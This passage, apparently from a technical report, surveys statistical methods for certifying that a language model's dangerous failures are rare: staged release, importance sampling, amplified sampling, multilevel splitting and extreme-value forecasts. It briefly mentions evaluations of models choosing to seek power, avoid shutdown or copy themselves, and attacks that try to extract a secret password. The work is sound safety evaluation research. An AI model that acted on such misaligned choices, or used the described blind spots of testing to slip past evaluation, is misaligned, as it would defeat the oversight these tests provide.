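A language model is far larger than these programs, and its developer usually has no mathematical definition of a dangerous answer to give to a solver. Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around the model. Suppose an agent could do serious harm by deleting a company's database, and its access controls make deletion impossible in 99% of tasks. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the number of clean tasks needed falls from 300,000 to 3,000. At the $10 per task assumed earlier, the cost falls from $3 million to $30,000.

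Those 3,000 tasks must come from the 1% in which the agent can delete the database, and the controls must work as described. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may differ from the real system, and that the proof itself may contain an error. A wrong proof gives no information about how high the failure rate is. Their 2011 article complains that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Without such figures, a certifier has little basis for deciding how much to doubt a proof.

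Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend planning for this kind of analysis from the start by building systems that suit formal proof and have few interacting parts. For an AI agent, this would mean putting dangerous actions behind a few small programs that engineers can check.

### Using early operation as evidence

Staged release starts with a few users and expands if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call the reasoning behind this "confidence bootstrapping". Some initial confidence justifies limited use, and a clean record from that use justifies wider use.

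They start with a prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults, so that its failure rate is zero. They assume nothing else about the failure rate and take the worst case. The worst case is an intermediate rate, low enough for a system to survive the early period but high enough to cause a failure later. The table shows how much further operation has a 95% chance of being free of failures, as a multiple of the failure-free operation so far.

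| Prior confidence that the system never fails | Further operation supported |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times |
| 72% | 0.5 times |
| 82% | 1 time |
| 90% | 3 times |
| 92% | 5 times |
| 95% | 100 times |

Suppose a developer has 90% prior confidence and runs the chat assistant for 1 million interactions without a failure. That supports 3 million more, for a total of 4 million. If each stage finishes without a failure, the total can rise to 16 million, then 64 million, then 256 million, and the fifth expansion passes 300 million. A developer who started with a uniform prior could increase the total by only about 5% at each stage, and would need 112 stages to pass 300 million.

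A clean record justifies a shorter period of further use when the number of users is growing. With 90% prior confidence, a year without failures in a fleet of constant size justifies three more years of operation. If the fleet has instead grown at a steady rate from nothing, a clean year justifies only one more, because more vehicles are now on the road. A sudden expansion shortens the period further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five clean years in a steadily growing fleet justify another 7.2 years, but quadrupling production at that point reduces this to 4.5 years.

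The chance that a trained model never fails is probably close to zero, so the table doesn't apply directly. Bishop and colleagues suggest using a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the period being considered. For the first million interactions, a rate of 1 in 100 million is low enough because it adds at most a 1% chance of failure. To stay within the same limit for all 300 million, the rate would have to be about 1 in 30 billion. The method is therefore more useful for deciding how to begin a release than for certifying the whole deployment.

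Several conditions also have to hold:

- The system must stay the same, or the developer must show that changes do not make it worse. Chat services often change their models and instructions.
- Later use must resemble early use. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer trial to predict winter driving, and a pilot among software engineers would be similarly weak evidence about patients asking for medical advice.
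- There must be no failures, because even one destroys the confidence built up under this model.
- The developer must notice failures when they happen, which depends on the grader, as with any other test.

### Who bears the risk of a staged release

The main objection to staged release is that it tests the system on users. Staged release takes as many interactions as testing before release to show that a failure is rare, but those interactions come from real use, where a failure may injure someone.

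Stopping a release quickly limits the harm. Suppose the assistant fails once in a million interactions, and the developer halts the release as soon as it detects a failure. If monitoring catches 30% of failures immediately, about 3.3 will occur on average before the halt, compared with 300 in a full deployment. If detection is slower, more will occur before the halt. When a single failure could kill many people, even the first may be unacceptable.

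The case for testing on users is also weaker when private tests are cheap. At one cent per short chat, a developer could run 3 million trials for $30,000 and would probably find this failure before anyone was hurt. Staged release is easier to justify for studying things that private tests cannot reproduce, such as users' reactions to a new system.

Developers of self-driving cars reduce the risk by putting a human driver in the test vehicle who can take over. A chat developer could have people read answers to medical questions before users see them, but this would be practical only for a small pilot. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that some systems may enter service under less strict requirements at first, but they regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. On that view, a developer should not present the early stages of a release as proof that the system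 already meets its final target.

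## Can failures be made more common in testing and the true rate recovered?

Estimating a rare failure rate is expensive because the tester has to observe enough failures. In n independent trials, the relative standard error r (the standard error divided by p) is about 1/√(np). The number of trials needed is therefore

n ≈ 1 / (p × r²)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, whatever the rate. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means 10 million trials, or $100,000 at the one cent per short chat assumed earlier. At 1 in a billion, it means 100 billion trials and $1 billion.

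Almost all of those trials are successes, and each success adds very little information. Physicists and statisticians avoid many of these trials by making the rare event more common in the sample and then correcting the estimate for that increase.

### Weighting the failures

As before, let D(x) be the share of deployment traffic that consists of request x, and q(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The failure rate is p = Σ D(x) × q(x). Suppose the tester draws requests from an altered distribution A(x) instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by A(x) gives

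p = Σ A(x) × [D(x)/A(x)] × q(x)

The tester gives each failed request x a weight of D(x)/A(x), adds up these weights, and divides by the number of trials. This method, called importance sampling, gives the true failure rate on average as long as A assigns some probability to every request that can fail.

For example, suppose 1% of requests to the chat assistant ask about taking two medicines together. The assistant fails on one in 1,000 of these and never fails on anything else, so p is 1 in 100,000. The tester draws half of the trials from two-medicine requests, which get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and half from all other requests, which get a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 200,000 trials, about 100 fail, and the estimate is

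100 × 0.02 / 200,000 = 1 in 100,000

The relative standard error is again 10%, but the test is 50 times smaller. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 good responses would therefore raise about 20 false alarms, compared with 1,000 in the direct test.

If each request either always fails or never does, the ideal altered distribution contains only failing requests, in the same proportions as in deployment. Every weight would then equal p, and one trial would give the exact answer. Unfortunately, building that distribution requires knowing p already. For any other choice, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts:

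(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − a)/a + χ²/a]

Here a is the share of altered trials that fail, and χ² measures how much the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in deployment. In the two-medicine example the two mixes are the same, so χ² is zero. A tester can calculate a from the results. But χ² depends partly on failures that the test never produced, and it causes most of the problems with these methods.

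### From single words to whole answers

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began this line of work on language models in 2024 with a deliberately simple problem. They gave very small models random inputs in which each word was chosen independently, and asked how often a particular target word would be the model's most probable next word. The true rates ran from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model, so direct sampling would almost never have produced the target.

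Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of method for estimating how often a model outputs a particular rare word. Importance sampling used the model's internal calculations to find inputs more likely to produce that word. The second method fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated its tail, which avoids having to find such inputs. Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, and both were more accurate than direct sampling. ARC acknowledges that single-word outputs are an unrealistic test case, because a developer worried about one word could filter it out.

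Wu and Hilton's comparison also made importance sampling look better than it would in a real test. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest targets these methods often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a correction fitted to the true rates, which a real tester would not know.

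Later researchers mostly study whole answers instead of single words. Many also fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a failure. This gives the failure probability for that prompt alone, so a tester who wants the overall rate p must still average over a sample of prompts.

### Learning which inputs fail

Kim and colleagues change the inputs. Each of their arithmetic problems is a template with blanks for names and numbers, and the original distribution makes every value of a blank equally likely. They adjust these probabilities over ten rounds with a procedure called the cross-entropy method. In each round they:

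- draw a batch of problems using the current probabilities;
- keep the ones the model got wrong, and weight them as above;
- move each value's probability a tenth of the way toward its weighted share of the failures.

The final sampling distribution includes a share λ of the original distribution, between 10% and 50%. This stops any weight from exceeding 1/λ, so a 10% share caps the weights at 10.

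The method needs only the model's answers and a way to check them, so it suits black-box testing. It works because a few input values cause most of the failures. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with a majority vote over 16 answers. For the same model and problem, the factor was 2.75 with eight answers and 1.06 with four. Across the 17 pairs of model and problem, using the largest vote and a 10% share, the median saving was a factor of 4.6, and only five pairs had a saving above a factor of ten.

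Even these figures may be optimistic for a tester starting from nothing. If the early batches contain no failures, the probabilities never change and the method is just direct sampling. Kim and colleagues left out pairs with too few failures to study. They also reported only settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time, which they could check because they had already computed that rate from a large store of answers. Real requests to a chat assistant don't come from a template with known probabilities, so a tester would have to use broader categories, as in the two-medicine example.

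### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt the same but sample answers from an altered version of the model that is more likely to respond harmfully. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered version writes a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the original would write it once in 500,000, that answer's weight is 1/10,000.

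The weight for an answer is a product of many ratios, one for each word the model generates, so small differences compound. If the original gives each word 5% less probability than the altered version does, a 200-word answer has a weight of about 1 in 29,000. At 4%, the weight is about eight times larger. Angell and colleagues limit this compounding by blending the altered version's word probabilities with the original's, or by returning to the original model after the opening words.

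Most estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per prompt agreed with those from 10,000 direct ones. Overall, weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. For failure probabilities around 1 in 10,000, about 500 samples were enough.

The direct counts were imprecise. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also excluded prompts with no failures in the direct sample, so it did not test the smallest estimates. For one question, the method estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion, which is too low for a direct count to confirm.

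Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose rates they could calculate another way. Most of these events were a particular word appearing in the output. An ordinary run gives the probability of that word at every step, so they could calculate its overall rate without waiting for it to appear. They then trained a copy of the model to produce the word more often while staying close to the original.

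About 1,100 weighted runs put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate for words that appear in 50-token outputs at rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Direct sampling would have needed 92 million runs. Even counting the training of the altered copy, the weighted method was more than 800 times as efficient.

The savings shrank when an event could happen in more ways, such as three words appearing in any order. In that case the best overall saving was a factor of 11, and for four of the five word sets the method was less efficient than direct sampling. A harmful answer can take far more forms than three words in any order. Both methods also need the model's internal parameters, so most outside evaluators can't use them.

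### Extrapolating from an amplified rate

Reichherzer and colleagues call their October 2026 method Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE). It requires two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after, and the word probabilities that each assigns. A setting, α, controls how the two are combined. The tester samples from the safety-trained version at α = −1, from the earlier version at α = 0, and from a combination that fails more often than either when α is above zero.

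The tester chooses a setting α* where failures are common but not nearly universal. The choice uses unlabeled samples, so the grader isn't needed until afterward. At α*, the tester grades about 1,000 answers and records the failure rate. The word probabilities of the failing answers also show how quickly those answers become less likely as α falls, and their average gives the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate. Extrapolating along a straight line gives

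P(α) = P(α*) × e^((α − α*) × s)

In the running example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α* = 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. If the slope were 1.7, the estimate for the safer version would be 0.121 × e^(−5.5 × 1.7), or about 1 in 95,000. If the slope were 1.9, the estimate would be a third of that. Over a distance of 5.5, even a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot, and so does any bend in the line. The tester can estimate the bend at α* but not over the rest of the distance.

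Of 41 estimates for targets where direct counting had found at least five failures, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of graded answers, 1,024, would have found no failures for 30 of 49 targets. The tests covered only one small model and short pieces of code.

### Reaching a rare event through less rare ones

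Another group of methods breaks a rare event into steps. If reaching level 1 has probability P₁, reaching level 2 from there has probability P₂, and so on, then

p = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_m

An event with probability 1 in 10,000 becomes four steps of 1 in 10, and each of those is easy to measure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea in a method called RareTrap, which needs only prompts and responses. One behavior they studied was producing responses thousands of tokens long. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that drew the longest responses, which set a cutoff for length. They then made small random changes to those 100 prompts, rejecting any change that brought the response below the cutoff, until they had 1,000 prompts again. Each repetition raised the cutoff.

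For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. Of the last 1,000 prompts, 23.3% reached the target of 6,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of direct trials would have produced fewer than one such response on average.

That figure comes from prompts that were random strings of 40 tokens from a smaller model's vocabulary, so it is not a failure rate in deployment. Switching to another small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates in four of their settings with direct counts and found close agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates.

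The method also requires a score that rises as a response gets closer to failure. Length is an ideal score of this kind, but it is harder to measure how close a response is to telling someone that a dangerous dose is safe. If the assistant's mistake is one wrong number in an otherwise ordinary answer, the early steps may discard the prompts that lead to it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to unfinished answers. Suppose a tester starts 100 answers to one prompt, each with a weight of 0.01, and after a few words two of them look risky. The tester replaces those two with 50 copies that share their weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and cuts the other 98 down to 50 that share the remaining 0.98. The original model then continues all 100. If five of the risky copies end in failure and no other answer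 does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

Because every word comes from the original model, the estimate is right on average even if the signal used to pick out risky answers is useless. A poor signal only makes the estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues take their signal from the model's internal activity, so black-box testers can't use this method either.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, rewrite finished answers instead. Their program cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors the rare property. They combine samples from several strengths of this preference and reweight them to match the model's original distribution. They used this method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. When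 Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own word events, it was accurate for moderately common words but never produced a word rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Parulekar and Liu apply the chain of levels to the model's internal activity in Wu and Hilton's single-word problem. Their method had less bias than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation. But when they penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, the extrapolation could score better because its estimates tended to be too high. A certifier has good reason to score methods this way, since an underestimate can lead to the release of a bad system.

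### Why an efficient estimate is not a certificate

In the earlier example of 200,000 trials, half the requests were about two medicines. If the assistant also fails on 1 in 100,000 of all other requests, its true failure rate is about 1 in 50,000. But the 100,000 trials on other requests have a 37% chance of producing no failures. The tester would then report a rate of about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, with a standard error of 10%.

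The estimate is still right on average, because a single failure among the other requests has 99 times the weight of a two-medicine failure and pushes the estimate up sharply. That doesn't help a certifier who runs only one campaign. Concentrating the test further on two-medicine requests makes the problem worse. If they made up 99.9% of the trials, only 200 trials would cover everything else and would almost certainly miss the other failures, yet the reported error would be smaller than before.

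Reichherzer and colleagues found the same problem in real models. To check ALE's extrapolation, they also weighted the failures from each amplified sample in the usual way. The table shows the three cases, from two benchmark tasks, where the amplified model reproduced the smallest share of the failures found by direct counting. Estimates are multiples of the direct count, with 95% intervals in brackets.

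| Task and model version | Failure rate by direct count | ALE extrapolation | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 329 | 1 in 8,300 | 1.31 (0.75 to 2.31) | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.02) |
| Task 502, earlier version | 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 (0.38 to 2.42) | 11 (0.19 to 52) |
| Task 502, later version | 1 in 12,500 | 0.12 (0.058 to 0.26) | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) |

In the first row, the weighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate, and its interval was narrow enough to look trustworthy. In the last row, both methods' estimates were far too low.

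Task 502 suggests how this happens. Safety training had taught the model to load files with a safe function. In the direct counts for both versions, every remaining failure was a program that used the safe function but didn't catch a certain error. Amplification reverses the training, so it presumably brought back unsafe loading and seldom produced the remaining failures.

More failures in the sample don't guarantee a better estimate. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the sampling further toward the failure-prone end. One estimate fell to 1/283 of the direct count because the new batch did not include a single answer that had supplied 99% of the estimate at a milder setting.

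Yang and colleagues use the variation in the weights to adjust their altered model during training, but they warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". The weights may vary little because the test has covered the failures well, or because it has missed the ones with large weights.

### The worst case

To see what such a test guarantees without assumptions, suppose a fraction λ of n trials comes from the original distribution and the rest comes from somewhere else. In the worst case, the system never fails on anything drawn from the other source. Only the λn original trials can then reveal a problem, so by the rule of three a test with no failures guarantees only

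p ≤ 3 / (λn)

Direct sampling with n trials would give a bound of 3/n, so the altered trials weaken the guarantee. With λ = 10%, 30,000 trials without a failure certify a rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. With λ = 0, they certify nothing. The rule for mismatched traffic gives the same bound, with W = 1/λ, because no request is more than 1/λ times as common in deployment as in this test.

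Any saving therefore has to come from an assumption about where the failures are. Suppose the tester runs 30,000 trials on two-medicine requests alone and sees no failures. The failure rate on those requests is then at most 1 in 10,000, and since they make up 1% of traffic, they contribute at most 1 in a million to the overall rate. If those requests account for at least a fraction c of all failures, the overall rate is at most 1 in a million divided by c.

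| Assumed minimum share of failures that involve two medicines | Ceiling on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1 million |
| 50% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

At 1%, failures are no more common among two-medicine requests than elsewhere, and the ceiling is the same as for 30,000 ordinary trials. Below 1%, the concentrated test is worse than direct sampling. A proof that all other requests are safe, as in Ray and Thakkar's method, would justify the top row, but a sampler that has learned where some failures are does not provide one.

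The same reasoning makes importance sampling better at showing that a failure rate is high than that it is low. The weights are never negative, and the weighted estimate is no higher than p on average. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate exceeds 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of test campaigns. So if the estimate is 1 in 1,000, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 1 in 20,000, wherever the failures are, provided that the grader is right. No comparable rule gives an upper bound. This argument applies to importance sampling and Liu and colleagues' method, but not to ALE's extrapolation, which can be too high on average.

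ARC describes an extreme case, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Searching for failures can't work here because finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, so a method that depends on finding one would give an estimate of zero. The probability is still easy to calculate by treating the codes as random, an assumption about the model that is well supported in this case.

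### Checking the assumptions where direct counts are affordable

Supporters of these methods can reply that the assumptions are testable. A developer can run an efficient method on failures common enough to count directly, check how often it is right, and then use it on rarer ones. Most of the studies above did some version of this.

For short chats, such checks can be affordable even at quite low failure rates. Ten observed failures give a relative standard error of about 32%, which is enough to catch an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. At a rate of 1 in a million, observing ten failures takes 10 million trials, or $100,000 at one cent each. At 1 in a billion, it would cost $100 million. For agent tasks at $10 each, the same check costs $100 million at 1 in a million, so the method would go unchecked over a much wider range of failure rates.

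A certifier who accepts a 5% risk of false certification also needs enough checks to show, with 95% confidence, that serious underestimates happen in at most 5% of uses. That takes 59 checks without a serious underestimate. ALE missed by more than a factor of three in four of 41 attempts, and at least one of those misses was an eightfold underestimate. A calculation that treats the attempts as independent puts the true share of misses at up to 21%, but they were not independent, since many shared a model, a prompt or a training run.

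A certifier could allow for estimates that are too low by adding a safety margin. If a method's estimates had never been more than ten times too low, an estimate below 1 in a million could support a target of 1 in 100,000. This seems reasonable when the new case closely resembles the ones already checked, such as the next version of the same assistant tested for the same failure. But a tenfold margin would have been too small for the weighted estimates in the table that were 24 and 77 times too low.

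The harder objection is that very rare failures may differ in kind from the ones a developer can count. Training tends to remove the failures that developers can see, and what remains may have other causes, as it did in Task 502. Yang and colleagues checked their method down to 1 in a billion, but a word that appears once in a billion runs is the same sort of event as one that appears once in 100,000. Nobody has shown that the same is true of rarer and more common cases of dangerous medical advice. A developer can reasonably use these methods to find failures, compare versions of a model and reject bad ones. But a ceiling on the failure rate far below what direct counts can reach would still depend on an untested assumption.

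## Can the rate of unseen failures be forecast from smaller samples?

A prompt that gets a safe answer in a test may still get a dangerous one if a user sends it again. Two tests can therefore both show no failures even if the riskiest prompt in one fails once in a billion attempts and the riskiest in the other fails once in 20. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed measuring each prompt's failure probability, from repeated responses or from the model's word probabilities, and using the highest values to forecast how high these probabilities will go in deployment.

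The method relies on how the highest risk found in any single prompt rises as a tester draws more prompts. In Anthropic's data, this rise usually follows a curve smooth enough to extend beyond the sample.

### What the method forecasts

Anthropic forecasts three quantities for a deployment of n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest failure probability of any of the n prompts.
- Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
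- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the system answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the failure probability of prompt i.

These measures can differ widely. If each of a million prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the worst-query risk is also 1 in 100,000 and no prompt is above the 50% threshold. But the aggregate risk is 99.995%, with about ten failures expected. Aggregate risk matters most to a certifier because it depends on the average failure probability, which is the failure rate p.

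All three forecasts use Q(n), the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The worst-query risk among n prompts is roughly Q(n). The behavior frequency for a threshold τ is 1/n′, where Q(n′) = τ. To forecast aggregate risk, Anthropic simulates a deployment, using measured failure probabilities for ordinary prompts and forecast probabilities for prompts too rare to appear in the evaluation.

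### From the highest scores to a forecast

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, for a wide range of distributions, the rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches a distribution from one of three families (Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull). A forecaster can therefore model the highest values without describing the whole distribution.

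Anthropic first converts each failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. Anthropic assumes that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. If that distribution has location μ and scale β, the share of scores above x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

When x is large, the inner exponential is small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε,

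log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β

So the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score is a straight line, a × ψ + b, with a negative slope a. Anthropic fits this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the tester sets the share to 1/n:

−log n = a × ψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

Anthropic's paper prints log n − b in the last step, which appears to be a sign slip. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a later study of the method, have the plus sign. Undoing the score gives

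−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, 10^(1/a), which is less than one.

Anthropic expects a Gumbel tail by analogy with how language models improve in training. When developers train a model for longer, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of search, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, and Anthropic suggests that future work test which family of distributions fits each case. The formula implies that, in a large enough deployment, some prompt will fail almost every time. If no prompt can fail more than one time in ten, the forecast will eventually be too high.

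### A worked forecast

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts for the chat assistant, and the fitted line implies that 1% of prompts have a failure probability of at least 1 in a million and 0.1% have one of at least 1 in 10,000. For the worst prompt, −log₁₀ p then falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of prompts rises from 100 to 1,000. It falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, reaching 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about 1.7% of the time (10^−1.78). At 100 million prompts it reaches 0.53, and the worst prompt should fail about 30% of the time.

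The same numbers confirm the sign error. With the line's values of a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5, the formula as printed would put the start of the top 1% at a failure probability of 98.6% instead of 1 in a million.

The next table keeps the top 1% where it was and changes the slope.

| Fall in −log p per tenfold increase in prompts | Where the top 0.1% begins | Worst of 100,000 prompts | Worst of 100 million prompts | Share of prompts that fail at least half the time |
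|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 32,000 | 0.29% | 8.6% | 1 in 2.5 trillion |
| 30% | 1 in 16,000 | 0.88% | 20% | 1 in 25 billion |
| 33.3% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% | 30% | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| 40% | 1 in 4,000 | 5.1% | 52% | 1 in 72 million |

The behavior frequency in the last column varies by a factor of about 35,000. Noise in a fit to ten points could easily produce slopes this different. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best unbiased estimate of how fast the scores rise has a standard error of about a third of its value. In this example, the range within one standard error includes falls of anywhere between 24% and 42%.

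The overall failure rate is less sensitive. Summing the probabilities along the original line gives about 400 failures from the riskiest 1% of prompts in 300 million interactions. The other 99% could add at most 300, because each has a failure probability below 1 in a million. With a 25% fall, the 400 failures become about 90, and with a 40% fall, they become about 1,150. Most of the 400 come from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000 but more common than 1 in a million, so forecasting the overall rate requires less extrapolation than forecasting the single worst prompt.

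### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic's main tests concerned requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each. Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. It used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk, and compared each forecast with the measured result.

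The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the evaluation scores and extrapolates from it, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast. The table shows the average logarithmic errors as multiplicative factors.

| Forecast | Typical error, ten highest scores | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 47 times | 235 times |
| Behavior frequency, dangerous information | 6 times | 4,500 times |
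| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 19 times | 330 times |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned answer.

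For dangerous information, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In Anthropic's best-known example, which extrapolates from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86%. If the 72% and the typical 47-fold error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these errors may not matter in practice, because forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average.

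The forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. They still don't meet the standard for a 95% confidence bound, which is allowed to be too low in at most 5% of campaigns. Multiplying the forecasts by ten would not reliably fix this, because even in the 900-prompt example 14% of them were off by more than a factor of ten, and some of those may have been underestimates.

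Most of these results use the probability that the model produces one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. Because a model can word the same information in many ways, Anthropic also ran a smaller test that sampled 100 or 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the worst prompt in the evaluation would remain the worst. The forecast was above 50% in three quarters of the cases where the highest failure probability was below 50% in the evaluation and above it in deployment. These deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, and Anthropic left out substances for which an early sample had already found a prompt that failed at least half the time.

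### Forecasting without a formula

Angell and colleagues make a more modest forecast that assumes no particular shape for the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation queries whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries is above τ is then

1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of evaluation queries have a failure probability above 10%, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query.

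Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, using a random 30% to forecast results on the rest, and the forecasts were close to the actual results. But each request had 25 paraphrases, so almost every unseen query had another version of the same request in the 30% sample. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, which is useful because wording matters so much, but it doesn't show whether the method can predict the effect of new requests.

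The method also assigns zero probability to any query riskier than the riskiest one already measured. This matters little when the deployment is about twice the size of the evaluation, as it was here, but a certifier usually wants a forecast for a deployment thousands of times larger than the evaluation.

A certifier could replace that zero with an upper bound from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 independently drawn prompts has a failure probability above 10%, then at most 0.3% of all prompts do, at 95% confidence. This bound requires accurate probabilities but no assumption about the tail. It still allows up to 900,000 such prompts in 300 million interactions, so a forecast that can give a much lower number is attractive.

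### Errors that later tests found

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the error in Anthropic's forecast into random noise, bending of the tail, and rare kinds of prompt that the evaluation missed.

The noise tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest scores in the sample as slightly more common than they are on average, so the line rises too fast. If the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast equals the worst score expected in a deployment 4.6 times as large. This bias may partly explain why Anthropic's forecasts were too high more often than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum warn against treating it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the tail and on the sizes of the evaluation and deployment sets.

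A straight-line forecast is too high if the scores level off and too low if they accelerate. Schwarzer and Niekum found average errors in both directions on real conversations from WildChat, depending on what the score measured.

The errors were more worrying on WildChat prompts marked as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, for eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast fell furthest short, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This ratio showed no consistent trend as models got larger.

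This test was harsh in one respect, since each forecast used only 44 prompts, while Anthropic used at least 100. The ten highest scores were therefore nearly a quarter of the sample, which is hardly an extreme tail. But the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change in what users ask cannot explain the errors.

Forecast errors can be much larger when the evaluation and deployment sets differ. In another experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. When both sets contained the same mix of attacks, the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 57. When the evaluation set contained only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment set only other kinds, the typical error was a factor of about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

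Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. A gentler version that barely changed the model cut it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. The approach is promising for a developer who needs repeated forecasts, but Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that the training might lower a model's risk scores without making it safer. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements that weren't used in training.

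### Using a forecast in certification

Measuring the probabilities can cost more than a direct test. In the worked example, the riskiest 1% of prompts have failure probabilities of at least 1 in a million. Observing ten failures at that rate costs about $100,000 for a single prompt, and the tester needs the ten highest scores. With only 100 responses per prompt, most of these prompts would show no failures, and the few that did would look far riskier than they are. Anthropic suggests stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. Angell and colleagues propose using their importance sampling method to estimate the probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu suggest the same for their method, but both methods require access to the model's internals.

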